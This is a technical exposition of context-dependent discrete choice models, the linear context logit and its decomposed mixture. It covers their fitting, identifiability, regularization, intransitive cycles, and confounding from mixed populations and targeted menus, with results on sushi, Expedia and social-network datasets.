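Besides making each weight linear in the menu's averages, the LCL requires the effects of all the averages to start from the same base weight, which is the weight when every average is zero. Suppose the weight on wine is 3 when a menu's average price is 1 and its other averages are zero, and 4 when the average price is 2. The slope for price is then 1, and the base weight is 2. Now suppose the weight is 5 when the average speed is 1 and the other averages are zero. The slope for speed has to be 3, so the LCL predicts a weight of 8 when the average speed is 2. If the weight there is actually 6, no choice of θ and A will fit all four menus.

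The line for speed needs to start from 4, but the LCL has only one intercept for the weight on wine, which every influence shares. This is unavoidable if each menu has a single set of weights, since both lines describe the same menu when all the averages are zero. Tomlinson and Benson get round it with a mixture of several sets of weights, which they call the decomposed linear context logit, or DLCL:

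Pr(i from C) = sum over k of π_k · exp([B_k + A_k·(x_C)_k]·x_i) / (sum over j in C of exp([B_k + A_k·(x_C)_k]·x_j))

The DLCL has one component for each feature k, and the weights in that component depend only on the menu's average of that feature, (x_C)_k. The vectors B_k and A_k contain the component's intercepts and slopes, respectively. The components' shares, π_k, add up to one. Across all components, the intercepts and slopes have d² parameters each and the shares have d, for a total of 2d² + d. With five features, the DLCL has 55 parameters and the LCL has 30.

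The mixture could mean that each person combines all the components, or that each person belongs to one component and the shares describe a population of different types of people. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so a good fit can't show which is right.

The mixture also costs the model its convexity, because the logarithm now applies to a sum of several logit probabilities. Tomlinson and Benson deal with this through expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between two steps:

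1. Given the current parameters, work out how likely it is that each choice came from each component. If two components have equal shares and give the observed choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the choice counts 75% towards the first component and 25% towards the second.
2. Refit the slopes and intercepts of each component with the choices weighted in this way, and set each component's share to the average of its percentages.

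The refitting in the second step is a convex problem, and no round of the procedure lowers the likelihood. The procedure can still stop at a local optimum.

Comparing expectation-maximization with Adam, which Tomlinson and Benson also used to fit the DLCL, shows how much this matters. Expectation-maximization found the better fit in 18 of 22 datasets. For hotel bookings, its negative log-likelihood was 805,055, compared with 837,569 for Adam, but for the question-and-answer site MathOverflow it was about 19,000 higher than Adam's. Nobody can be sure that either method found the best parameters, which is a good reason to interpret the entries of the simpler LCL instead, as Tomlinson and Benson do.

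### Twenty datasets

Tomlinson and Benson fitted both models to 20 real datasets. Seven come from surveys and hotel bookings, including 5,000 people's favourite sushi, 276,593 bookings on the travel site Expedia, and 5,376 judgements about which of two US congressional districts has the more compact shape. They rescaled every feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one so that the entries of A would be comparable.

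The other 13 datasets are social networks, which record who emailed, texted, rated or replied to whom. Tomlinson and Benson turned these into choices by looking at contacts between friends of friends. If Ana writes to Ben and Ben writes to Carla, then Ana's first message to Carla counts as a choice. The menu is everyone Ben has written to but Ana has not yet contacted. When several people linked Ana to Carla, the researchers picked one at random. Six features describe each candidate, including how many people contact them, how many contacts they share with the chooser, and how recently they wrote to the chooser.

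Before fitting the LCL, Tomlinson and Benson checked whether weights change linearly with the average features of the options. They sorted the MathOverflow choices into 100 groups by the average popularity of the people on the menu and fitted a separate conditional logit to each group. The weight on shared contacts rose steadily from group to group. When they sorted by the average number of shared contacts instead, the weight fell steadily. The two lines had different intercepts, which motivated the DLCL. The same test on emails from the energy company Enron produced curves, so the LCL is only an approximation there.

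The main test is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the drop in negative log-likelihood from adding the context matrix to a conditional logit. If the matrix contributes nothing, the statistic should be around d², the number of added parameters. A much larger value is evidence of context effects. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the LCL fitted significantly better than the conditional logit in all 13 networks and in four of the other seven datasets.

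The district judgements show how much the test's result depends on the number of parameters. With all 27 measures of shape, the statistic was 367, well below the 729 expected by chance, so p was 1.0. With only six of the measures, the same judgements gave a statistic of 297, against 36 expected by chance, and p was below 10⁻¹⁶. The test also assumes that all choices are independent, which may be false when the same people choose repeatedly.

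### Significance, size and prediction

In a large dataset, a tiny p-value shows only that the context matrix is not zero. The drop in negative log-likelihood per choice is a better measure of the size of the improvement, because it converts into the average percentage by which the LCL raises the probability of the options people chose.

Tomlinson and Benson measured prediction separately, on a held-out fifth of each dataset (the most recent fifth in the networks). For each choice, they ranked the options from most to least probable and recorded the position of the chosen option, from 0 at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. The average of these positions is the mean relative rank, and lower is better.

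| Dataset | Choices | p, likelihood-ratio test | Average rise in probability of the actual choice | Mean relative rank, conditional logit | Mean relative rank, LCL | p, difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% | 0.2727 | 0.2737 | 0.31 |
| Expedia | 276,593 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.7% | 0.3859 | 0.3800 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Text messages (SMS-C) | 2,732 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.0% | 0.3115 | 0.3145 | 0.28 |
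| Facebook wall posts | 68,776 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.2% | 0.2176 | 0.2037 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |
| MathOverflow | 137,455 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 16% | 0.1365 | 0.1131 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 12,750 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.0% | 0.1891 | 0.1440 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |

Prediction improved most on Bitcoin-OTC, a network of trust ratings among Bitcoin traders, where the mean relative rank fell by 24%. On a menu of 11 people, this moves the chosen person from an average of 1.9 places below the top of the model's ranking to 1.4. The evidence of a context effect is just as overwhelming for Expedia, but the rank fell by only 1.5%. In the SMS-C network, the LCL fitted the full dataset noticeably better but was no better at predicting the later messages.

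The LCL predicted significantly better than the conditional logit in nine of the 13 real networks and two of the seven other real datasets. A failure to predict better doesn't rule out context effects, though. Tomlinson and Benson also simulated a network whose choices followed an LCL. There, the LCL raised the probability of the actual choices by about 6%, but the mean relative rank barely moved, from 0.1360 to 0.1357. A shift in weights can change the options' probabilities without changing their order, and then the ranks stay the same. A significant improvement can also occur without context effects. In the simulated network that had none, the mean relative rank fell from 0.1513 to 0.1512, which was still a significant difference (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷).

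Differences between people may also explain why the LCL predicts better than a conditional logit. To check this, Tomlinson and Benson compared a mixed logit, which divides people into groups with different but fixed weights, with the DLCL, which adds context effects to such a mixture. In MathOverflow, the LCL lowered the negative log-likelihood by 20,538 compared with the conditional logit, but the mixed logit lowered it by 60,055. Adding context effects to the mixture lowered it by only another 4,550. In Bitcoin-OTC, adding context effects to the mixture still clearly improved prediction, reducing the mean relative rank from 0.173 to 0.140.

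Expedia is a doubtful example of context effects without distinct groups of customers. Tomlinson and Benson give it as one because their mixed logit barely fitted better than the conditional logit. But on the bookings they kept back, the mixed logit had a mean relative rank of 0.320, far better than the LCL's 0.380. They had also fitted the mixtures with Adam, and expectation-maximization later improved the DLCL's fit more than 17 times as much as the LCL had improved on the conditional logit. A mixture evidently captures a good deal about hotel bookings that a single set of shifting weights can't.

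Other researchers have since found gains over fixed weights. In *Pacos*, Li and Zhao (2023) predicted how people would rank online sellers of five products. The LCL scored higher than the conditional logit for every product, averaging 0.774 against 0.748, where random guessing scores 0.5. *DeepHalo* (2026) tested the DLCL on Expedia bookings with 91 features. The DLCL had a lower average loss per booking than a fixed-weight logit (2.560 against 2.624), and it also beat three neural networks that ignore context. On *DeepHalo*'s London travel data, the DLCL again did much better than the fixed-weight logit, but one of the neural networks that ignore context did better still. The DLCL's advantage in London may therefore come more from its flexibility than from context.

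### Large entries that vanish

The LCL is appealing because people can interpret the entries of A. Tomlinson and Benson picked out the five largest entries for sushi and for Expedia, then tested each one alone by refitting the model with every other entry set to zero.

| Dataset | Average on the menu | Weight it changes | Entry in the full matrix | Entry when alone | p when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
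| Sushi | popularity | popularity | −0.28 | −0.11 | 0.081 |
| Sushi | availability | being a roll (maki) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Sushi | oiliness | oiliness | −0.20 | −0.26 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sushi | popularity | availability | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Sushi | availability | oiliness | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Expedia | location score | price | −0.47 | −0.13 | 0.002 |
| Expedia | on promotion | price | 0.27 | 0.13 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
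| Expedia | review score | price | −0.19 | −0.13 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Expedia | star rating | price | 0.15 | 0.20 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Expedia | price | star rating | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.046 |

The entry for availability's effect on the weight for rolls is 0.24 in the full sushi matrix, but it shrinks to 0.04 when tested alone and doesn't detectably improve the fit. An analyst who looked only at the full matrix would have reported that availability makes people keener on rolls. The entry probably shrinks because features overlap. The sushi people eat most often is probably also the sushi most shops sell, so menus with high average popularity tend to have high average availability. The full model can then give one of them a large positive entry and the other a large negative entry that mostly cancels it. When the other entries are fixed at zero, nothing offsets a large value, so it would make the fit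 worse.

Testing an entry alone has the opposite weakness. The entry may look important because it stands in for others that the analyst has removed. A complementary test would remove a single entry from the full matrix and check whether the fit gets worse, but Tomlinson and Benson report only tests of entries alone. They also chose which entries to test by looking at the same data, which makes the p-values too small. This hardly matters for oiliness, whose p-value is only about 5 × 10⁻⁵ even after multiplying by 36, the number of entries in the matrix.

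The oiliness result is also the most convincing because the menus were random. Each person ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn from a hundred, and Tomlinson and Benson treated the top-ranked one as the choice. People who saw oilier menus were less inclined to pick an oily sushi, and since nobody's tastes affected what was on their menu, the menus themselves must have caused the difference.

The effect is small. The average of ten random options varies much less than the options themselves, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. A menu that is oilier than usual by that amount lowers the weight on oiliness by about 0.08. Between two pieces of sushi that are one standard deviation apart in oiliness, this reduces the odds of choosing the oilier one by about 8%. An effect this small would rarely change which of ten options ranks highest, so it is not surprising that prediction didn't improve.

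Randomizing the menus doesn't prove that any individual's weights changed, either. If some people love oily sushi and others avoid it, those who love it will split their choices among more options on an oily menu, so each oily option will get a smaller share. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that the result may be a similarity effect. When they used a mixture model to allow for groups with different tastes, adding context effects gave p = 0.0089, which is above their significance threshold of 0.001.

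On Expedia, four of the five largest entries concern price, and all four remain significant when tested alone. People accepted higher prices when more of the hotels were on promotion or when the hotels had more stars. They were less willing to accept high prices when the hotels had good locations or good reviews. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that people who search for five-star hotels are not looking for the cheapest room, whereas people who search for well-reviewed ones want a good deal.

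Location has by far the largest entry in the full matrix, but star rating improves the fit most when each entry is tested alone. The separate likelihood-ratio statistics for the five entries add up to about 125, compared with 3,712 for the whole matrix. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the other 20 entries or from the combined effect of several entries, which a list of the largest entries doesn't show.

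Unlike the sushi menus, Expedia's menus depend on what each customer searched for and what the site decided to show. The explanation about five-star hotels concerns who sees which menu and does not require the menu to change anyone's preferences. In a survey about cars, some of the largest entries arose because the designers had matched the menus to what each person planned to buy. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) reweighted the Expedia data to correct for differences in who saw which hotels, and the context effects on price became smaller but did not disappear.

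## What choice data can and cannot reveal about shifting weights

The three restaurant menus couldn't show whether price or wine had shifted the diner's weights, even if a million diners chose from them. More diners would give better estimates of the choice probabilities, but those estimates can't distinguish between two context matrices that imply the same probabilities on those menus. Parameters are identifiable from a dataset when no other values would give the same choice probabilities on every choice set in it. Tomlinson and Benson worked out exactly when the LCL's parameters are identifiable.

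A single feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose someone chooses among desserts that differ only in sweetness. The log-odds between two desserts (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the weight on sweetness times the difference in sweetness, so an analyst can work out the weight for each menu. Say it is 1 on a menu with an average sweetness of 0, and 0.5 on a menu with an average of 1. The LCL's weight is θ + A x_C, so

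θ + 0·A = 1

θ + 1·A = 0.5

which gives θ = 1 and A = −0.5. An analyst who had seen only the second menu would know only that θ + A = 0.5. Those values would fit, but so would θ = 0.5 and A = 0, which means no context effect at all.

### How varied the menus must be

With more features, the analyst still has a set of linear equations to solve. Let β_iC be the logarithm of option i's probability on menu C, minus the average of that logarithm over all the options on the menu. These numbers contain the same information as the probabilities, and under the LCL

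β_iC = (θ + A x_C)·(x_i − x_C)

Multiplied out, this is a sum of unknown parameters, each times a known number. The base weight θ_p is multiplied by the amount by which option i exceeds the menu's average on feature p. The entry A_pq is multiplied by that same amount times the menu's average of feature q. Each option on each menu therefore supplies one equation in the d² + d unknowns, with the coefficients

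[x_C; 1] ⊗ (x_i − x_C)

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies the second vector by each entry of the first in turn. The LCL is identifiable if and only if these coefficient vectors, taken over every option on every menu, span all d² + d dimensions, which means that d² + d of the equations must be independent.

For the desserts, an option one unit sweeter than its menu's average gives the vector (0, 1) on the first menu and (1, 1) on the second. These two vectors span the plane. More menus with an average sweetness of 1 would add only multiples of (1, 1).

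A menu of k options gives at most k − 1 independent equations, because the options' deviations from the average add up to zero. The three restaurant menus had two options each, so they gave three equations for 12 unknowns.

Tomlinson and Benson also give two conditions that are easier to check. One requires the data to include at least d + 1 menus whose averages are affinely independent, where d is the number of features. With one feature, this means two different averages. With two, it means three averages that don't lie on one line, and with three, four that don't lie in one plane. If average wine quality rises in fixed proportion to average price across menus, the averages lie on a line, and the data can't show how weights would change on an expensive menu with poor wine.

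These d + 1 menus are sufficient if each also contains d + 1 options whose own features are affinely independent. The log-odds within each menu then determine its d weights, and the d + 1 sets of weights determine θ and A. With two features, three menus of three options would be enough. They give six equations for six unknowns, so they can't also test whether the weights change linearly.

### Datasets that fall short

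Sixteen of Tomlinson and Benson's 20 real datasets pass the exact test, including all 13 social networks. The table shows the other seven datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Options per menu | Independent equations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 6 | 10 | 42 | 42 |
| Expedia | 5 | up to 38 | 30 | 30 |
| District shapes, selected measures | 6 | 2 | 42 | 42 |
| District shapes, all measures | 27 | 2 | 368 | 756 |
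| Cars, first survey | 4 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Cars, second survey | 7 | 2 | 34 | 56 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 21 | 6 | 449 | 462 |

Only the second car survey fails the simpler condition on menu averages, because it has seven affinely independent averages and the condition requires eight. Three of its features record whether a car is a sedan, an SUV or a hatchback. If every car in the survey was one of the three, any two of those features would determine the third, which would explain the shortfall.

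Missing equations also affect significance tests. For the district shapes with all 27 measures, the likelihood-ratio statistic of 367 was compared with an expected value of 729. That value is too high because only 368 combinations of parameters affect the predictions, and the conditional logit already accounts for 27 of them. The expected value is therefore closer to 341, which lowers p from 1.0 to about 0.16. The test still gives no evidence of a context effect, but the result is much less emphatic.

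### What a penalty adds

One common remedy is L2 regularization, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the quantity being minimised. Among parameter values that fit equally well, it selects those with the smallest sum of squares. Tomlinson and Benson write that this "identifies the model in all cases". It does guarantee a single best answer, but when the data can't distinguish between parameter values, the penalty determines which are selected.

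Suppose the analyst has seen only dessert menus with an average sweetness of 1, so that θ + A = 0.5. A slight L2 penalty selects θ = A = 0.25. On a menu with an average of 3, the estimated weight is 1.0, but the true weight is −0.5. An L1 penalty on both parameters would not give a unique answer, because θ = 0.5 with A = 0 has the same sum of absolute values as θ = A = 0.25.

The optimizer may not find the best solution under the penalty. The five largest entries for alternative-fuel cars include the effects of SUVs and sports cars on the weight for station wagons. When each of these two entries was fitted alone, the estimates were 0.98 and 0.96, but each gave a slightly worse fit than setting the entry to zero. Zero also incurs a smaller penalty, so neither estimate can be the best one under the penalty.

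A penalty can also make a fitted model predict context effects when the data contain none. In Seshadri and colleagues' model, u_xz is the amount that option z's presence adds to the utility of option x. If all the menus are pairs, adding the same number to u_xz and u_zx changes no predictions for those menus. An L2 penalty removes this ambiguity by setting u_xz to half the log-odds of x over z, which Seshadri and colleagues call possibly the best outcome one could hope for from pairs alone. But suppose the pairs fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the person prefers a to b by odds of 2 to 1. Adding any third option then raises the predicted odds to 2^1.5, or about 2.8 to 1, although nothing in the data supports an increase.

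That model is also never identifiable from menus of any other single size. It is identifiable from all possible menus of two sizes, unless those menus are the pairs and the full set of options. The LCL avoids this problem because its parameters belong to features that many options share. For example, all the sushi menus had ten options, but their average features varied enough to identify the LCL. In models that allow larger groups of options to act jointly, the separate effects on each option aren't identifiable without extra constraints. According to *DeepHalo*, the choice probabilities do determine how a group of options changes the difference in utility between two others.

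An analyst can report every answer that fits the data instead of choosing one. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) does this for random utility models by estimating upper and lower bounds on the choice probabilities for menus nobody has seen yet. In the dessert example, the weight for the menu with an average of 3 is 0.5 + 2A. If the analyst assumes that A lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. A range that wide is not much use to a restaurant, but it shows that even the sign of the weight is unknown.

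### Choices between two options

Many preference datasets contain only pairs, and there the LCL has a peculiar weakness. It can pass the identifiability test and still leave open whether the context affects anything. With two options, the menu's average is halfway between them, so the log-odds of i over j are

(θ + ½A(x_i + x_j))·(x_i − x_j)

Any square matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N. Entry S_pq is the average of A_pq and A_qp, and N_pq is half the difference A_pq − A_qp. So S_pq = S_qp, N_pq = −N_qp, and the diagonal of N is zero.

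Multiplying out the log-odds gives four terms in S. Two of them, x_i·S x_j and x_j·S x_i, are equal and cancel. For N, the terms x_i·N x_i and x_j·N x_j are zero, while the other two reinforce each other. The result is

θ·(x_i − x_j) + ½(x_i·S x_i − x_j·S x_j) + x_i·N x_j

The first two terms are the difference between u(x_i) and u(x_j), where

u(x) = θ·x + ½ x·S x

This is a utility that doesn't depend on the menu. It is curved because it contains squares and products of features. No number of pairwise choices can distinguish S from such a utility, so only N can provide evidence that context matters.

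With one feature, N is zero, and pairs can't reveal a context effect at all. Take θ = 1 and A = −0.5 again, with desserts of sweetness 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so the weight is 0.25, and the log-odds in favour of the sweeter dessert are also 0.25. Now take someone with the fixed utility u(x) = x − 0.25x², whose ideal sweetness is 2. This person values the two desserts at 1 and 0.75, so the log-odds are the same. Only a third dessert, with a sweetness of 6, separates the two explanations:

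| Sweetness | Share, two on offer, either explanation | Share, three on offer, shifting weight | Share, three on offer, fixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 36% | 56% |
| 1 | 44% | 59% | 43% |
| 6 | – | 5% | 1% |

The third dessert raises the average to 3 and lowers the weight to −0.5, so the person with shifting weights now prefers the least sweet dessert. The odds between the first two desserts don't change for the person with a fixed ideal.

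This casts doubt on one of the LCL's successes, where it used six measures of district shape and fitted far better than the conditional logit. Of the 36 entries in A, 21 belong to S and 15 to N. People may have a fixed idea of compactness that isn't linear in the six measures. One could test this by adding the squares and products of the measures to the conditional logit, then checking whether N improves the fit further. Tomlinson and Benson's comparison omits that step.

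The decomposition also explains most of the shortfall in the first car survey. Three of the survey's four features are yes-or-no, such as whether the car is a hybrid. The square of a two-valued feature is a linear function of that feature, since a straight line passes through any two points. Choices therefore can't separate such a feature's diagonal entry in S from its base weight, which accounts for three of the four missing equations.

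### Preferences that go in a circle

The antisymmetric part can make a person prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no fixed utility allows, curved or not. Suppose there are two features, the base weights are both zero, and

A = N = [0, 1; −1, 0]

A higher average of the second feature raises the weight on the first, while a higher average of the first lowers the weight on the second. Options a, b and c lie 120° apart on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

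| Menu | Average | Weights | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (0.25, 0.43) | (0.43, −0.25) | a, 70% |
| b and c | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | b, 70% |
| c and a | (0.25, −0.43) | (−0.43, −0.25) | c, 70% |

In each pair, the log-odds are the sine of 120°, or 0.87. When all three options are on offer, their average is zero, so both weights are zero and each option is chosen a third of the time.

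A 70% cycle is also too strong to come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Anyone who ranks a above b and b above c must rank a above c. Across any mixture of such rankings, it follows that

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

If each option beats the next with probability p, this inequality becomes 3p − 1 ≤ 1, so p can't exceed two thirds. Three groups of equal size that rank the options abc, bca and cab reach that limit. The limit also applies to one person whose ranking changes from moment to moment. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the inequality to people who chose 15 times between each pair of items. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses it as one of several tests of 20 language models choosing between gambles, and reports systematic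 violations of transitivity in many of them.

Cycles weaker than two thirds are more ambiguous. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) discusses dice that beat one another in a circle because their faces have different spreads. Independent random utilities can also produce cycles, but a cycle of three can't exceed 61.8% on every link. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, as in the Bradley–Terry model, these utilities can't produce a cycle.

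Even a strong cycle can arise without weights that follow the average. In Makhijani and Ugander's own model, an option wins if it beats the other on at least two of three attributes. Bower and Balzano give another explanation in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, where people compare each pair only on the features that stand out in that pair.

Cycles seem to be rare in most real data. Makhijani and Ugander found 90 among the 161,700 possible groups of three in a dataset of joke ratings, and none in three of seven elections. Match-ups between characters in the video game *Street Fighter* had far more, 476 out of 6,545. But a lack of cycles doesn't show that N is zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Suppose three options have fixed utilities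 of 2, 1 and 0, and N adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The log-odds are then 1.5 for the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would require the last to be 3, the sum of the other two. The order is still transitive, so the cyclic component shows only in the sizes of the preferences.

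The term x_i·N x_j also appears in models that researchers designed for intransitive preferences. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims's blade-chest model (2016), for example, gives each player in a game a strength γ and two vectors, one for attack and one for defence. The log-odds that a beats b are

a_chest·b_blade − a_blade·b_chest + γ_a − γ_b

Setting each chest vector to x, each blade vector to ½N x and each strength to u(x) gives exactly the LCL's formula for pairs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form in a reward model for AI systems. It adds a term v_i·W v_j, with an antisymmetric W, to the usual difference between two scores. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such terms to older generalisations of expected utility theory.

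The LCL is easier to fit than these models because it starts from measured features, whereas they learn a vector for each option. Makhijani and Ugander proved that a model can't produce cycles if its log-likelihood is concave in the scores it learns for each option. Models that learn such scores and do produce cycles therefore lose concavity's guarantee that every local maximum is a global one. The LCL can produce cycles and keep this guarantee because it doesn't have to learn the features.

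### Where zero lies

Even when the LCL is identifiable, its base weights depend on an arbitrary choice. They are the weights on a menu whose average features are all zero, and the analyst decides what counts as zero. If the analyst measures every feature from a new point m, the menu's average becomes x_C − m, and its weights are

θ + A x_C = (θ + A m) + A(x_C − m)

The context matrix stays the same, but the base weights change from θ to θ + A m. Within each menu, every option's utility changes by the same amount, so no prediction changes.

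For the desserts, the base weight is 1 if the analyst measures sweetness from 0, 0 if from 2, and −1 if from 4. The diner's base weights on price, speed and wine were −1, 1 and 1. If the analyst measures price from the fast-food price level, the weights become −1, 2 and 0, as if wine didn't matter. If the analyst measures it from the expensive restaurants' price level, they become −1, 0 and 2, as if speed didn't matter.

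Tomlinson and Benson measured each feature from its average in the dataset. If a booking site added many luxury hotels, the average price would rise and the base weights would change, even if every customer kept choosing as before. Measuring price from zero dollars avoids that, but the base weights then describe a menu with an average price of zero.

The origin matters more when the data don't determine A and a penalty has to. With only the dessert menus that have an average sweetness of 1, an L2 penalty gave A = 0.25. If the analyst measures sweetness from 1 instead, all those menus have an average of zero, so A doesn't affect their predictions and the penalty sets it to zero. The same choices therefore imply a context effect only when sweetness is measured from the original zero.

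For pairs, moving the origin also changes how much of a preference seems to be fixed. In the 70% cycle, the base weights are zero with the origin at the centre of the circle, so the whole pattern comes from N. With the origin at option a, the base weights are (0, −1). Since a is at zero, x_i·N x_j is zero for any pair that includes a, and the preferences for a over b and for c over a seem to come entirely from fixed weights. The log-odds around the circle sum to 2.6 with either origin.

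Huang and colleagues need a similar convention to separate the consistent part of people's preferences from the cyclic part. The separation requires the vectors that represent the answers to average to zero, so they give every vector a length of one and assume that the vectors point evenly in all directions. If the vectors for a set of answers don't average to zero, the term meant to capture cycles can also contain part of an ordinary ranking.

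## Apparent shifts caused by mixed populations and targeted options

Even when the menus are varied enough to identify every entry of the context matrix, an entry can be nonzero without anyone's weights having changed. Most choice datasets pool many people with different tastes, so the weights fitted to the whole group can shift from menu to menu while each person's weights stay fixed.

### Groups with different tastes

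The mixed logit describes a population of several groups, each with its own fixed weights. If group k has weights θ_k and makes up a share π_k of the population, the choice probabilities are

Pr(i from C) = sum over k of π_k · exp(θ_k·x_i) / (sum over j in C of exp(θ_k·x_j))

Suppose half of a restaurant's customers like sweet desserts, with a weight of 2 on sweetness, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −2. The menu has a plain dessert with a sweetness of 0 and a sweet one with a sweetness of 1. The restaurant then adds a second sweet dessert, also with a sweetness of 1.

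| Customers | Plain, two on offer | Sweet, two on offer | Plain, three on offer | Each sweet one, three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like sweetness | 11.9% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| Dislike sweetness | 88.1% | 11.9% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Everyone | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 28.7% |

Within each group, the odds between the plain dessert and the original sweet one stay at 7.4 to 1 in favour of the one that group prefers. For the restaurant as a whole, the odds go from even to about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the plain dessert, because the customers who like sweetness now divide their orders between two desserts. The customers as a whole violate IIA, although no individual customer does. Each group's probabilities have a different denominator, so the denominators no longer cancel when the groups' probabilities are added together.

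An LCL fits both menus exactly with a base weight of 1.17 and a context entry of −2.35. An analyst who interpreted this entry literally would conclude that sweeter menus make people value sweetness less. The negative entry for oiliness on the random sushi menus may have the same cause.

A mixed logit can't violate regularity, however. Within each group, a new option adds a positive term to the denominator without changing the existing numerators, so every existing option becomes less likely. The population's probabilities are averages of the groups', so they fall too, for any number of groups.

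A rise in an existing option's share rules out mixed tastes as the whole explanation only if the same mix of people sees both menus, because the proof uses the same population shares π_k before and after the new option arrives.

### Menus that depend on the person

Online shops try to show people things they will like, so different people see different options. Tomlinson and colleagues call the resulting distortion "choice set confounding" and illustrate it with people choosing a pet.

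A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat one time in four. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog three times in four. Nobody ever picks a fish, and having one on the menu doesn't affect anyone's choice between the other two. But cat people see the menu with a fish only a quarter of the time, while dog people see it three quarters of the time. With 320 people who choose once each, the numbers are:

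| Menu | Cat people who see it | Dog people who see it | People who choose the dog | Observed share | Share if everyone saw this menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 60 | 60 | 15 + 45 = 60 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 20 | 180 | 5 + 135 = 140 | 7/10 | 5/8 |

If everyone saw the same menu, 20 of the 80 cat people and 180 of the 240 dog people would choose dogs, for a share of 200 out of 320, or 5/8, with or without the fish. An analyst who can't tell the two groups apart sees the dog's share rise from 1/2 to 7/10 and may conclude that fish make dogs more appealing. The rise looks like an attraction effect with the fish as the decoy, and it violates regularity, even though both groups obey IIA.

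In general, the share of people who choose option i from menu C is

Pr(i | C) = sum over people a of Pr(a | C) · Pr(i | a, C)

The share in the whole population would use Pr(a) instead of Pr(a | C). Confounding can occur only if people have different preferences and the menus they're offered depend on those preferences. Otherwise, the two shares are equal.

Testing a model on held-out choices from the same source won't expose the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among 20 options, with menus that favoured what each person liked. As they strengthened the targeting, models that didn't account for who was choosing got better at predicting held-out choices from targeted menus and worse at predicting choices from random ones.

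### Any pattern of choices

The pet example is a mild case. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a mixed logit with targeted menus can produce any system of choice probabilities whatsoever. The proof is a short construction:

1. Write down the choice probabilities to reproduce, for every possible menu.
2. For each menu, invent a person whose fixed utilities are the logarithms of that menu's probabilities.
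3. Show each person only the menu they were invented for.

Each menu then has exactly the required choice probabilities, because the only person who sees it was designed to produce them. With n options there are 2^n − 1 possible menus, so seven people are enough when the options are a cat, a dog and a fish.

Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, proves a similar result for people who have strict rankings and always pick their favourite. Wang concludes that any test of IIA or regularity on observational data is a test of two assumptions at once, so a failure might mean that people's preferences shift, or only that the menus depended on those preferences.

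The invented people are far-fetched, and each sees only one menu. When the same person chooses repeatedly from different menus, an apparent shift in weights is harder to attribute to differences between people. Even then, what the person wants may change between occasions, and the menus may change to match, as when a traveller searches for a business hotel one week and a family resort the next.

A much more ordinary kind of targeting is enough to imitate the LCL. Suppose people's weights w follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ₀. A recommender system fills each person's menu with k options from another normal distribution, centred on that person's w and with covariance Σ. The menu's average x_C is then a noisy measurement of the person's weights. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the expected weights of someone who sees menu C are

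E[w | C] = θ + A x_C

where A = Σ₀(Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹ and θ = (1/k)Σ(Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹μ. This is the LCL's formula, although nobody's weights depend on the menu. With one feature, variances of 1 and four options per menu, A is 0.8 and θ is only 0.2μ. Longer menus measure the person more precisely, so A approaches 1 and the base weights approach zero. The match to the LCL is approximate, because the choices of an average person are not the same as the average of everyone's choices.

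The model by Seshadri and colleagues, in which each option on the menu changes the utility of the others, can also be interpreted in two ways: the menu may change what people want, or it may be evidence of what they already want. Tomlinson and colleagues derive an equivalent model from the second interpretation by describing a person by the options they are offered, such as "someone who is offered a fish", in place of facts about the person.

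### Trucks, commutes and hotels

When menus are matched to people's tastes in this way, people seem to like a feature more the more of it the menu contains. This gives the context matrix positive diagonal entries, the sign that Tomlinson and Benson associate with the attraction effect.

They found three such entries among the five largest in the survey about alternative-fuel cars, where each person chose among six hypothetical vehicles. The largest, 1.06, was the effect of trucks on the weight for trucks. Vans and station wagons had entries of 0.94 and 0.88, and all three remained highly significant when tested alone. The base weight for trucks was −0.49, so a menu whose average was half a standard deviation more truck-heavy than usual would make someone who disliked trucks indifferent to them.

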